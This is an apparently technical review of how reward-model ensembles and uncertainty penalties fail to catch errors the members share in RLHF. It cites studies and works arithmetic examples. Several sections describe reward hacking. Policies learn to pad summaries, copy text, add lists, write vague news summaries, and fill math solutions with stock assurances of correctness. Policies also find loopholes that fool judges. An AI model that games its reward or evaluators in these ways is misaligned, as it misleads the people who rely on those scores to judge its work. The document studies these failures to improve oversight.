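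In one experiment, researchers trained neural networks on 5,000 points from the curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x). Large networks fitted the curve well, and the members of an ensemble disagreed most outside the range of the training points, as they should. Smaller networks could not follow the curve everywhere. Their ensembles made errors inside the training range, where data were plentiful, and the spread of their predictions did not reliably show where those errors were. Monte Carlo dropout failed in the same way, as did two ensemble methods designed to produce extra diversity.

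A different estimate did track these errors. The researchers had a network output both a prediction μ and a variance σ² for each input, and trained it on the loss

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

For a given input, this loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared distance between the prediction and the training values. A network that cannot fit the curve at some point can therefore lower its loss by reporting a large variance there. The estimate works because it compares predictions with known values of y, which ensemble disagreement does not use. This makes the method hard to apply to reward models, because a preference label is a single noisy choice and gives no quality value. If the labels were biased, the remaining error measured against them would also look small, however wrong the scores were.

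The large size of modern reward models does not settle how much inadequacy matters, for reasons that Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) explain in *Position*. They divide epistemic uncertainty into five sources, grouped by whether they cause bias, cause variance, or come from a change in the data. The result below comes from applying this division to an ensemble whose members differ only in random seed.

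| Source | Meaning | Part of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No parameter values in the class match the truth | c |
| Estimation bias | Finite data and regularization pull every trained model the same way | c |
| Data uncertainty | Another sample of training data would have given other scores | c, since all members use one sample |
| Procedural uncertainty | Another random seed would have given other scores | u_j |
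| Distributional uncertainty | The scored responses differ in kind from the training data | Both |

A large enough neural network can approximate almost any function, which removes the approximation error but not the estimation bias. Developers use regularization to stop a network from memorizing its data, and it biases every ensemble member towards smooth functions. Jiménez and colleagues show the result on a curve that oscillates rapidly on its left side, where the data contain almost no noise. All members of their ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low there, and the error appeared in its estimate of noise instead. Learned variance was useful to Abbas and colleagues because of this same behaviour. A developer who takes the noise estimate literally would blame noisy labels for the model's error.

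Statisticians have long known about this gap. *DEUP* (2021), a paper on predicting a model's errors directly, traces it to work by Box and Draper in 1959 and warns that a learner relying on variance alone "can be confidently wrong". *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about ensembles and dropout. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes how much this matters. It accepts that the spread of a calibrated model's predictions cannot encode the bias, but argues against Jiménez and colleagues that such a model can still be trustworthy locally. That argument holds only if the uncertainty estimates match the true probabilities, which an ensemble's scores cannot confirm.

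### A common pretrained model

Developers usually fine-tune every member from the same pretrained language model, using a tiny amount of preference data compared with the data that model learned from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In one pair that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version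 scored variations of "Love" highest.

To rule out other differences, the researchers trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and stabilized about a third of the way through. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A similar gap between models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma did not close even with that much data. The researchers also found a striking gap in a published pair trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that pair's training method was designed to preserve features of the pretrained model and may have preserved the bias too.

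These results don't show which answer is better, but two reward models that differ so consistently cannot both be right. If all the ensemble members start from Llama, they share its leaning and are unlikely to disagree about it. Adding members based on Gemma would make the ensemble disagree where the two families differ. Leanings common to both families would still go undetected, and such overlap is considerable in at least one related field. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that the errors of vision-language models correlate at 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families.

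Preference data can correct a bias that ensemble members inherit, at least where the comparisons bear on it, but if the labels themselves are biased, more comparisons only make the members learn that bias more reliably. A developer who sees disagreement fall as the data grow cannot tell whether the members are losing an inherited bias or learning one from the labels.

### Shared parameters

The members of an ensemble of output heads share both a starting point and a network, the trunk, which turns each response into a list of features z. Each head computes its score from z alone. If two responses have the same z, each head gives them equal scores, so the heads cannot disagree about which is better. The ensemble cannot represent anything the trunk discards, even if separately trained networks would have picked it up.

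Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured this in a published model of a four-legged robot. The model predicts changes in the robot's state rather than reward, but the model's uncertainty estimate has a similar purpose, because the developers subtract the ensemble members' disagreement from the robot's reward during training. The five members share a recurrent trunk, and 89% of each member's parameters are identical across the ensemble.

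Singh divided each ensemble's squared error by the squared error that its spread implied. In an ensemble with no shared error and a nearly deterministic robot, this ratio would be below 1, because averaging makes the mean more accurate than its members. For predictions one step ahead, the released model's ratio was 174. Singh also trained ensembles whose members shared a trunk and ensembles whose members were trained independently. On held-out data, the ratio was 7.6 with a shared trunk and 2.6 with independent training, although the test used only four trajectories. At 100 steps, on 20 trajectories, independent training improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 1.8.

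The improvement limits how much harm the sharing could have done, but it does not isolate that harm, because the independent ensemble also had 3.5 times as many parameters and its members saw the data in different orders. Even that ensemble had larger errors than its spread implied, as one would expect if part of the error arose because the whole model class was inadequate. Disagreement was still useful for ranking predictions by error. In the released model, its rank correlation with error was 0.90 at 100 steps, far above the 0.36 that Gleave and Irving reached with reward models. Singh trained no policy, so the study does not show whether the undersized penalty would have made the robot behave worse.

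### What different pretraining changes

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much ensembles of reward models improve when the members don't share a pretrained model. Models from different companies differ in many ways, so they pretrained their own. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Within each size, the models differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text used for training. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

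The policy summarized Reddit posts in one of the three tasks and answered as a helpful assistant in another. The reward models for both learned from human preferences. In the third task, the policy wrote news summaries that had to be consistent with their source, and the reward models learned from labels for whether one text follows from another.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. At the largest size, their average accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Optimization revealed larger differences. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models from other pretraining runs gave that response much lower scores than it did. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network gave it higher scores than those models did and also overestimated it, as one would expect if they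 had inherited some of the same errors. The gap remained in the larger models.

The researchers then compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a pretrain ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while those of a finetune ensemble shared one run and differed only in fine-tuning. A larger reward model with 11 billion parameters acted as the judge, and the win rate was the share of prompts on which it scored the optimized response above one from the original policy. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n with the largest members, the win rates were:

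| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean score | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean score | 90.0% |

Varying only the fine-tuning seed gained 2.0 points, and varying the pretraining as well gained another 2.7. More than half of the gain therefore came from avoiding errors that members of an ordinary ensemble would have shared. The order was the same in reinforcement learning, where the judge's scores sometimes fell while the learned reward kept rising. This happened most prominently with single reward models and most rarely with ensembles with varied pretraining.

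The gains came mostly from averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, the minimum, and an uncertainty penalty (the mean minus one standard deviation). The methods generally differed little, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. The penalty did slightly better only for the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Different pretraining made the members' errors easier to average out, but gave the penalty little advantage over the plain mean.

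### Exploits that survived

Win rates can improve while a policy learns undesirable behaviors, so the researchers also inspected the policies' outputs. They identified five ways the outputs had moved far from both the original policy and the preference data, and tracked each one during reinforcement learning against a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models.

- About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data contained lists. After training, about half of the policy's answers did.
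- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of characters that a Reddit summary had in common with its post also doubled, because the policy copied more.
- Factual news summaries became much shorter.
- They also lost most of their specifics, as the share of summaries containing numbers fell rapidly.

Policies trained on individual members developed the same habits, so the researchers conclude that the members agreed on the errors. But the list habit reached about 50% with only three of the five members, so the members probably disagreed somewhat about lists. These runs used the plain mean, and a penalty might have weakened the list habit. For length, copying and the missing numbers, all the members pushed the policies in the same direction, so a penalty would have had much less disagreement to act on.

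Judging by the preference data, the shared errors have different causes. Labellers preferred Reddit summaries that were slightly longer and copied slightly more, so the members learned a weak tendency that optimization then amplified. Lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so a simple bias in the labels cannot explain the members' preference for them. The reward for news summaries measured only factual consistency, and short, vague summaries scored well because they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member could learn that target accurately and still fail to reward the informative summaries that readers want. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this easy strategy is also why ensembles helped so little with news summaries.

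### Agreement far from the data

Ensemble members can agree even on responses unlike their training data, where the ensemble is supposed to be uncertain. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the competing answers are hard to separate, but underestimated it for examples far from the training distribution. Optimization can push the policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues also note that Monte Carlo dropout may have the same weakness, since it has no built-in measure of distance from the data.

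A linear example shows how members can diverge and still give too little warning. Let x be the length of a summary, scaled so that the training data run from 0 to 1. Quality equals x in that range and stays at 1 for anything longer. Each member learns a slope w_j from the training data, and the slopes average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a summary of length x above 1,

mean score = x

true quality = 1

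shared error = x − 1

standard deviation of the scores = 0.1x

Disagreement grows with distance, but the shared error grows ten times as fast. At x = 10, the members overrate the summary by 9 points, while their scores have a standard deviation of only 1. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves a reward of 0.9x, which still rises with length. To stop the rise, κ would have to be at least 10, and a penalty that strong would also reject many good responses on which the members differ. A variance penalty does eventually stop the rise, because the variance grows with x². With λ = 0.5, the reward is x − 0.005x², which peaks at x = 100, a hundred times the length of the longest summary in the training data.

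The members agree here because the training data tightly constrain the slope. More data of the same kind would make the slopes even more similar, but would still contain no summary long enough to show that the trend should end. Real reward models aren't linear, but they can all tend to extrapolate smoothly from what they learned, in which case every member extends the same trend.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that pairs of reward models agreed less about how to rank summaries as reinforcement learning went on, especially when their pretraining differed. The summaries also grew longer under every member. An ensemble can therefore show rising disagreement overall while its members still reward the exploit that the policy is learning.

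### Why the gold-model experiment looked better

Eisenstein and colleagues agreed with Coste and colleagues that ensembles help in best-of-n, but found them less effective in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues ended overoptimization there by combining conservative rules with a light KL penalty, while Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that their ensembles did not prevent. Those exploits appeared when the ensembles used the plain mean, so the choice of rule may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the experiment with the gold model could not detect some shared errors.

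The gold model both labelled the training data and judged the results. Let its score be g = q + c_g, where c_g is its own error. An experiment that treats g as the truth measures member j's error as

r_j − g = (c − c_g) + u_j

The experiment measures member-specific errors in full, but it measures only the part of the shared error that differs from the gold model's. Biased labels are the clearest example of a hidden error, because the gold model that introduces the bias is also the standard for judging the labels. The experiment can still reveal shared errors that the gold model doesn't have, such as those that arise because the members are smaller or were pretrained differently.

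Eisenstein and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using human labels for two of their tasks. Their main judge was trained on the same labels as the ensemble, so it could still share faults with the members. They therefore repeated some comparisons using PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the reward models' data, as the judge. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. The main judge had failed to detect some of this, which is direct evidence that a judge trained on the same preferences can leave errors undetected. Their counts of lists and characters did not require a judge.

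Other differences between the two studies may contribute to their conflicting results. They used different tasks and language models. Coste and colleagues tracked quality throughout a training run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty. Neither group repeated its experiment with the other's kind of judge, so the gold model's contribution to the conflict remains unmeasured. The results are compatible if the penalty removes member-specific errors and Coste and colleagues' design made most of the visible errors member-specific.

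### Biases in current reward models

The T5 models behind these exploits are small by current standards, and developers have since worked hard to clean preference data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the familiar biases persist in five public reward models. Four were recent models built on Llama or Qwen, with up to 8 billion parameters, and one of these led a standard leaderboard. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. The test questions had known answers and covered mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

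One test added the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers. A wrong answer should score higher with the hedge than without it, because it misleads less. All five reward models favoured the direct wrong answer. Hedging the correct answers instead reduced the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong ones by 22.6% on average. All five also favoured answers that agreed with the user. On questions that a reward model otherwise got right, a user's wrong suggestion led it to favour the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

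Length bias, by contrast, differed in direction. The older model favoured long answers to mathematics problems, while several newer ones penalized them so much that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for length. An ensemble of these five models would tend to disagree about long answers. The formula for expected disagreement in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* has a separate term for systematic biases that differ between members. Averaging would partly cancel biases of opposite sign, but it would preserve the bias against hedging, which has the same sign in all five models.

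An uncertainty penalty could worsen a shared bias against hedged answers. The penalty only lowers scores, so it cannot correct a shared underestimate, and it may lower the scores of hedged answers further because members may differ in how much they underrate them. Suppose a correct but hedged answer has a true quality of 3 and gets scores of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, while a confident wrong answer has a true quality of 0 and gets 0.9 from every member. The mean favors the correct answer, by 1.0 to 0.9. Subtracting half the variance lowers the correct answer's score to 0.8 and leaves the wrong answer's at 0.9, so the wrong answer is selected.

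The bias against hedging appears across several base models and more than one developer's training data, so a single pretrained model can't be the whole cause. A widespread preference among labellers for confident answers would explain it, but the study did not identify the cause.

Fein and colleagues did find a way to reduce it without retraining. A reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, h, from which its output layer computes the score. The researchers took questions with a hedged and a direct version of the same answer, averaged h over each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every response before scoring it:

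h_new = h − (p · h) p

The two groups differed on average only along p, so removing that component makes their averages equal. With a linear output layer, their average scores are then equal too. The remaining differences between individual cases proved useful. After the correction, each reward model tended to favour direct answers on questions it ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions it got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The same technique reduced length bias, with accuracy falling slightly to 69.3%.

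The correction relies on the researchers' judgement that hedging is sometimes right and on paired examples they wrote to isolate hedging, not on disagreement between ensemble members. It can therefore remove only biases that someone has already thought to look for. It also failed on agreement with the user. Removing that direction could not reduce the models' support for wrong suggestions without side effects such as weakening their support for correct ones, apparently because the models represent the bias and the useful signal in much the same way.

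## What optimization does with a shared error

A shared error does damage only if optimization leads the policy to responses that contain it. The argument that this will happen despite an uncertainty penalty has four premises:

1. The policy can produce some responses that every member overrates.
2. The penalty does not lower the scores of those responses.
3. The optimizer prefers the responses with the highest penalized scores.
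4. With enough search, it finds the ones that every member overrates.

Each premise is plausible, but how far it holds depends on the policy, the optimization method and the amount of search. As worded, the premises also don't quite imply the conclusion, because a response can be overrated and still score lower than another.

### Overrated by enough to win

A response with a true quality of 1 and a shared error of 2 scores about 3, so it loses to a correctly scored response with a quality of 4. The argument therefore holds only if optimization can reach responses whose true quality plus shared error (q + c) exceeds the quality of the best correctly scored candidate.

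The better the policy already is, the less room there is for such responses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied language-model judges that accept or reject an answer without seeing a reference solution. Only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted, so the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most the policy's error rate. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. With an answer format that suppressed reasoning, accuracy stayed at about 20% while training raised the acceptance rate from 72% to 94%. In a separate run, the model could reason step by step and started at 84% accuracy. After training, its acceptance rate exceeded its accuracy by less than 9 points.

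The four premises leave out the case in which all members underrate a good response. Optimization then makes that response rarer. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports one example in which language-model judges shared a doubt, and the model trained on their verdicts refused as a result. Using a jury of judges did not remove the doubt.

### What the penalty leaves in place

Because the shared error cancels out of disagreement, the second premise fails only where shared errors tend to come with extra disagreement.

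Zhou proves a related result for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose that half of all wrong answers look plausible, that each of two judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others, and that the judges are otherwise independent. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, 25% of the wrong answers would pass both judges, but 41% do, because both tend to accept the plausible ones. The proof covers every rule for combining verdicts under which an extra acceptance never counts against an answer. No such rule can reject the answers that all judges are almost certain to accept.

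This proof doesn't cover uncertainty penalties, because raising one judge's score can lower the penalized reward. But the penalty is close to zero when all the judges accept an answer with near certainty.

To measure the effect, Zhou combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and accepted an answer only if all three did, which is the minimum rule for yes-or-no verdicts. On the 1,319 test problems, this ensemble accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. That was the mildest of three runs, which averaged 65% after training. The policy had trained only against the Qwen judge, yet the Llama judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48% to 57% and the Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%.

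In the mildest run, the three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers after training. Independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would have all accepted about 497. Each judge accepted most wrong answers, which is enough to explain most of the unanimous mistakes without any correlation between the judges.

### Which exploit comes first

Best-of-n fits the third premise exactly, because it keeps the highest-scoring candidate. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only outputs the policy produces, so it may reinforce a common exploit with a moderate reward more than a rare one with a high reward.

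Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), using single judges that sometimes accept worthless answers. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to produce 14 kinds of worthless answer at controlled rates, then trained it by reinforcement learning. Before this training, they calculated each kind's exposure, which is the rate at which the policy produces it times the rate at which the judge accepts it. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. The kind it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

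When one kind of answer replaced another later in a run, the judge accepted the new kind more often than the old. So the premise that optimization favors the highest-scoring answer fits the later stages of reinforcement learning better than the early ones.

### How much search is enough

Before the special fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses, or about 1 in 9,200, belonged to any of the 14 kinds. At that rate, a best-of-n search would include at least one such response 0.3% of the time with n = 32, about 10% with n = 1,000 and 66% with n = 10,000. The search would select that response only if a judge scored it above all the others.

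Best-of-n only has to sample a winning exploit once, while reinforcement learning has to sample it many times. In the main runs, a policy collected 234 to 804 rewarded examples of an exploit before learning it. In three control runs without the fine-tuning, the policy learned no exploit within 300 training steps, or 76,800 responses. Exploiting a shared error can therefore take far more search than a developer ever runs, although a stronger policy might produce effective exploits more often.

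More search also finds more good responses. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) works this out for a verifier that passes every correct answer and passes a wrong one with probability ε. If the policy is correct with probability α, the share of wrong answers among those that pass is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

The share doesn't depend on the number of samples. With ε = 0.1, it is 29% when the policy is right 20% of the time and 91% when the policy is right 1% of the time.

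The number of samples matters indirectly, by changing which problems get a passing answer. Easy problems need only a few attempts, so the passing answers that further sampling adds come mostly from hard problems, where they are more likely to be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programs checked by unit tests. When the evaluation penalized faulty programs that passed their tests, the risks of further sampling soon outweighed the benefits for weaker models.

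With a graded reward, best-of-n also selects more extreme errors as n grows, because it keeps only the top score.

### A bound for best-of-n

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on overstatement, the amount by which the selected response's mean score exceeds its true quality:

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v ln n)

Here b is a constant offset that the members add to every candidate for a prompt, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The quantity v measures how widely the mean's error varies between candidates. For Gaussian errors, it is the variance, v = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

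The proof is short. Let z_k be the mean's error on candidate k, leaving out b. The selected candidate's error cannot exceed the largest of the n errors, so it is enough to bound that maximum. For any λ > 0, e^(λ · max z_k) is no larger than the sum of the n terms e^(λ z_k), and each of these averages at most e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

expected maximum ≤ (ln n)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln n / v), where it equals √(2v ln n).

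This reasoning holds whichever of the n candidates a rule selects, so the bound also applies to selection with an uncertainty penalty. The bound gives no reason to expect the penalty to do better than the plain mean.

Take Var(c) = 0.4, Var(u) = 0.6, b = 0 and n = 10,000. The upper bound is about 4.3 for one member, 3.1 for five and 2.7 for infinitely many. Typical overstatement is smaller because candidates also compete on quality. If quality has a variance of 1, and quality and both kinds of error are normal and independent, the winning score averages about 3.85√(1 + v), where 3.85 is the average maximum of 10,000 standard normal draws. Quality, shared error and member-specific error each contribute to that average in proportion to their variance.

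| Members | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Part from the shared error | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 2.72 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 3.12 |
| No limit | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.30 | 3.26 |

Afrin and Shihab's simulations also stayed well below the bound. They tried 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, with up to 8 members and 32 candidates, and simulated 50,000 prompts for each. The highest average overstatement was 56% of its bound.

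Averaging helps considerably when measured by the number of candidates searched. An unlimited ensemble searching 10,000 candidates has the same bound as a single reward model searching about 40. The ensemble would have to search ten billion candidates for its bound to rise back to 4.3.

In this example, true quality also rises with n, in fixed proportion to the overstatement. The shared error wastes part of the search but doesn't make the selected response worse on average. This result depends on the normal distribution, and the bound can fail when errors have more extreme values.

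The bound also covers candidates that a search proposes one at a time in response to earlier scores, but only if, given everything that came before, the mean's error still averages zero and varies no more widely than the bound assumes. Reinforcement learning can break this condition even without extreme values. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated policy training can do so by moving towards responses on which the members are no longer calibrated. If the policy reaches a region where all the members overrate almost everything, the average error there is well above zero and the bound no longer applies.

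### Does the penalty steer the policy towards shared errors?

In the table, the shared error's contribution to the overstatement grows from 1.09 to 1.30 as the number of members increases. With less member-specific error to find, the search selects a response with more shared error but also higher quality. A penalty that removed every member-specific error and nothing else would have the same effect as the unlimited ensemble.

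We can say that a penalty steers the policy towards shared errors, or only that it leaves the policy exposed to them. For example, suppose 1,000 responses have high scores: 500 are good, 400 are bad responses that one member overrates, and 100 are bad responses that all members overrate. A penalty that removes exactly the 400 leaves 600 responses, including the 100 that all members overrate. The share of bad responses falls from 50% to 17%, while the share of responses that all members overrate rises from 10% to 17%.

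An optimizer favors the highest-scoring answers that survive the uncertainty penalty, so the outcome depends on whether those answers are good or bad. A policy that chose at random from the surviving answers would give far fewer bad ones than before the penalty.

| Highest mean scores before the penalty | Next highest | Selected without penalty | Selected with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated by one member | Good | Bad | Good |
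| Overrated by one member | Overrated by all | Bad | Bad, jointly overrated |
| Overrated by all | Either | Bad, jointly overrated | Bad, jointly overrated |
| Good | Either | Good | Good |

"Exposed" is accurate when the responses that every member overrates already score highest, in which case the penalty changes nothing. This should be common when developers compare the penalty with the plain mean of the same ensemble, because averaging already shrinks member-specific errors. In a five-member ensemble, a response that one member overrates outranks an equally good response that all five overrate only if that member's error is more than five times as large as the shared one.

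The penalty steers optimization toward responses that every member overrates when responses with large member-specific errors would otherwise have won. Even then, it replaces one bad response with another, which is a loss only if the new one is worse. The harm is clearer in cases like that of response D, where the penalty rejects a good response in favour of a bad one.

Combining more verdicts can also let more shared errors through. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example, restated here for 1,000 answers, of which 400 are correct. A verifier always accepts 360 of the correct answers and never accepts the other 40. Of the 600 wrong answers, it accepts 240 on 5% of calls and the other 360 on 75%. With a single call per answer, it accepts 360 correct answers and, on average, 282 wrong ones, so 56% of the accepted answers are correct. A majority vote over very many calls accepts the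 same 360 correct answers, rejects the 240 wrong answers that the verifier rarely accepts, and accepts all 360 that it usually accepts, so 50% of the accepted answers are correct.

An uncertainty penalty could do better than the vote here because it would use the disagreement that the vote discards. The calls still split three to one on the 360 wrong answers, while they are unanimous on the 360 correct ones that pass.

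### Steering during reinforcement learning

Training can strengthen a surviving exploit in a way that best-of-n cannot. Lyu and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each according to how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average.

Suppose four of eight responses receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. Each rewarded response is then 0.94 standard deviations above the average. If three of the four were rewarded because of a member-specific error, and a penalty reduces their rewards to 0, the remaining response is 2.47 standard deviations above the average. Training now reinforces that response 2.6 times as strongly. This speeds up learning if the response is good, but if the response is an exploit that all the members overrate, it strengthens the exploit by the same factor. Lyu and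 colleagues' results are consistent with this arithmetic. They saw exploitation only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded response in its group.

In repeats of four runs, a rule blocked one kind of worthless answer. The policy exploited another kind each time, and in three of the four runs exposure had predicted which kind. The judge already accepted these other answers before the block, so the block changed which flaw the policy used but did not create a new one.

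This substitution is an instance of what writers on AI alignment call the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked* describes how a penalty meant to exclude one behaviour can lead an optimizer to the most similar behaviour that the penalty misses. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the replacement may be just as dangerous. If an uncertainty penalty blocks an exploit that the ensemble members disagree about, the nearest replacement could be a milder version that they all reward.

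The most direct evidence of steering comes from a smaller experiment by Zhou, which used 128 problems and three training runs. Training the policy against the strict three-judge ensemble shifted a held-out judge's verdicts more than training it against a single judge did. That would be expected if the strict rule closes off exploits that work on only one judge and leaves those that work on most. But Zhou suppressed reasoning to keep accuracy low and used the strict rule instead of a variance penalty. Showing that a penalty steers a policy would require training from the same starting point with and without it, then using known answers to count the jointly overrated responses.

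### A reward averaged over four evaluators

In a longer training run, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used several evaluators to supply the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to solve GSM8K problems without showing it the answers. An evaluator model read each problem and solution and was asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes".

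With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% in six trials, almost matching a model trained on the true answers. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model filled its solutions with stock phrases to the effect that the answer was the only logical one, or repeated the final answer over and over.

They next averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model in training and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but by the end of the run accuracy was again falling while the reward kept rising. Most of the evaluators rewarded the same formulaic solutions, much as every member rewarded the longer summaries in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

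This reward had no disagreement penalty, but averaging logarithms already lowers the reward more than averaging probabilities does when one evaluator dissents. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average probability is 0.75, while the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.31. A solution could earn a high reward only if no evaluator gave "Yes" a very low probability.

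The experiment does not show how much a penalty would have helped. "Most" evaluators endorsed the bad solutions, so a penalty may still have had some disagreement to act on. One evaluator was also the model being trained, and it could have become more lenient as its weights changed. Rentschler and Roberts present the ensemble result only as a curve and do not state how many runs it represents. The models were small, and the task was a single set of school problems.

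Early in the run, the same kind of reward that eventually ruined the model tripled its accuracy. Evaluators with shared faults can be useful for a long time if their judgements are mostly right about the solutions the policy currently produces.

### Every subset of five judges

Afrin and Shihab tested a much lighter search in the small GSM8K experiment where the penalty gained one problem over the plain mean. Three of their five reward models were DeBERTa models, one was based on Gemma and one on Mistral. To separate the effect of ensemble size from the choice of members, they evaluated all 31 subsets, from single models to the full set. They used each subset to select from the same candidates, with n up to 32. The data covered 320 problems, including 120 for the final test.

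At n = 32, the full ensemble selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overstatement by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The researchers calculated overstatement after removing each prompt's constant offset, which doesn't affect the selection.

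The rule for combining scores made little difference to the answers. The researchers compared the plain mean with the minimum, an uncertainty penalty, weights based on the members' error covariances, the CARE method and the single model that had done best on other data. None clearly beat the mean, although the penalty, the minimum and the covariance weights each led it by one problem. The interval for the penalty's lead runs from −1.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Using the single model instead of the mean increased overstatement by 0.104 without improving the answers.

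An earlier audit by the same researchers, on 200 test prompts, suggests why the gains in quality were small. Four of these reward models had an effective ensemble size of only about 1.5. Moving from one model to four reduced overstatement by 33% with one generator and 46% with another, but it reduced the quality lost by not selecting the best candidate by only 10% and 16%. The audit used a held-out reward model in place of true quality, and each ensemble size used different members, so the comparison is only descriptive.

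The GSM8K audit covers only one task and one generator, a model with 360 million parameters that was right in 3% of its attempts. It is also weak evidence about heavy optimization, because the search bound at n = 32 is 2.6√v, compared with 4.3√v at n = 10,000, and the generator had never trained against the judges.

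## When the shared error is heavy-tailed

With normally distributed errors, a shared error wastes part of a best-of-n search, but true quality still rises with n. This result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If very large errors stay common enough, nearly every high score comes from one, and more optimization stops improving quality or even undoes earlier gains.

### Heavy and light tails

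Let F̄(x) be the probability that a random quantity exceeds x. The quantity is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞

This means that F̄ falls more slowly than any exponential. A power law such as F̄(x) = 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, and so is the lognormal distribution. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

When a sum of heavy-tailed terms is very large, usually one extreme term is responsible. Suppose two independent errors each have probability 1/x³ of exceeding any large value x. Their sum can exceed 100 because one of them exceeds 100 by itself or because both exceed 50. The chance of the first is about 2 in a million, and the chance of the second is about 6 in 100 billion, which is about 30,000 times smaller. The opposite is true of normal errors. If two standard normal errors add up to more than 10, it is about five billion times as likely that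 both exceed 5 as that one exceeds 10 by itself.

The same reasoning applies to a score r = q + e, where q is the response's quality and e is a reward model's whole error (c + u_j for member j of an ensemble). If e is heavy-tailed and q is light-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error on a response of ordinary quality. If both are normally distributed, a high score usually reflects both higher quality and a positive error.

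### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed how heavy-tailed error affects the KL penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

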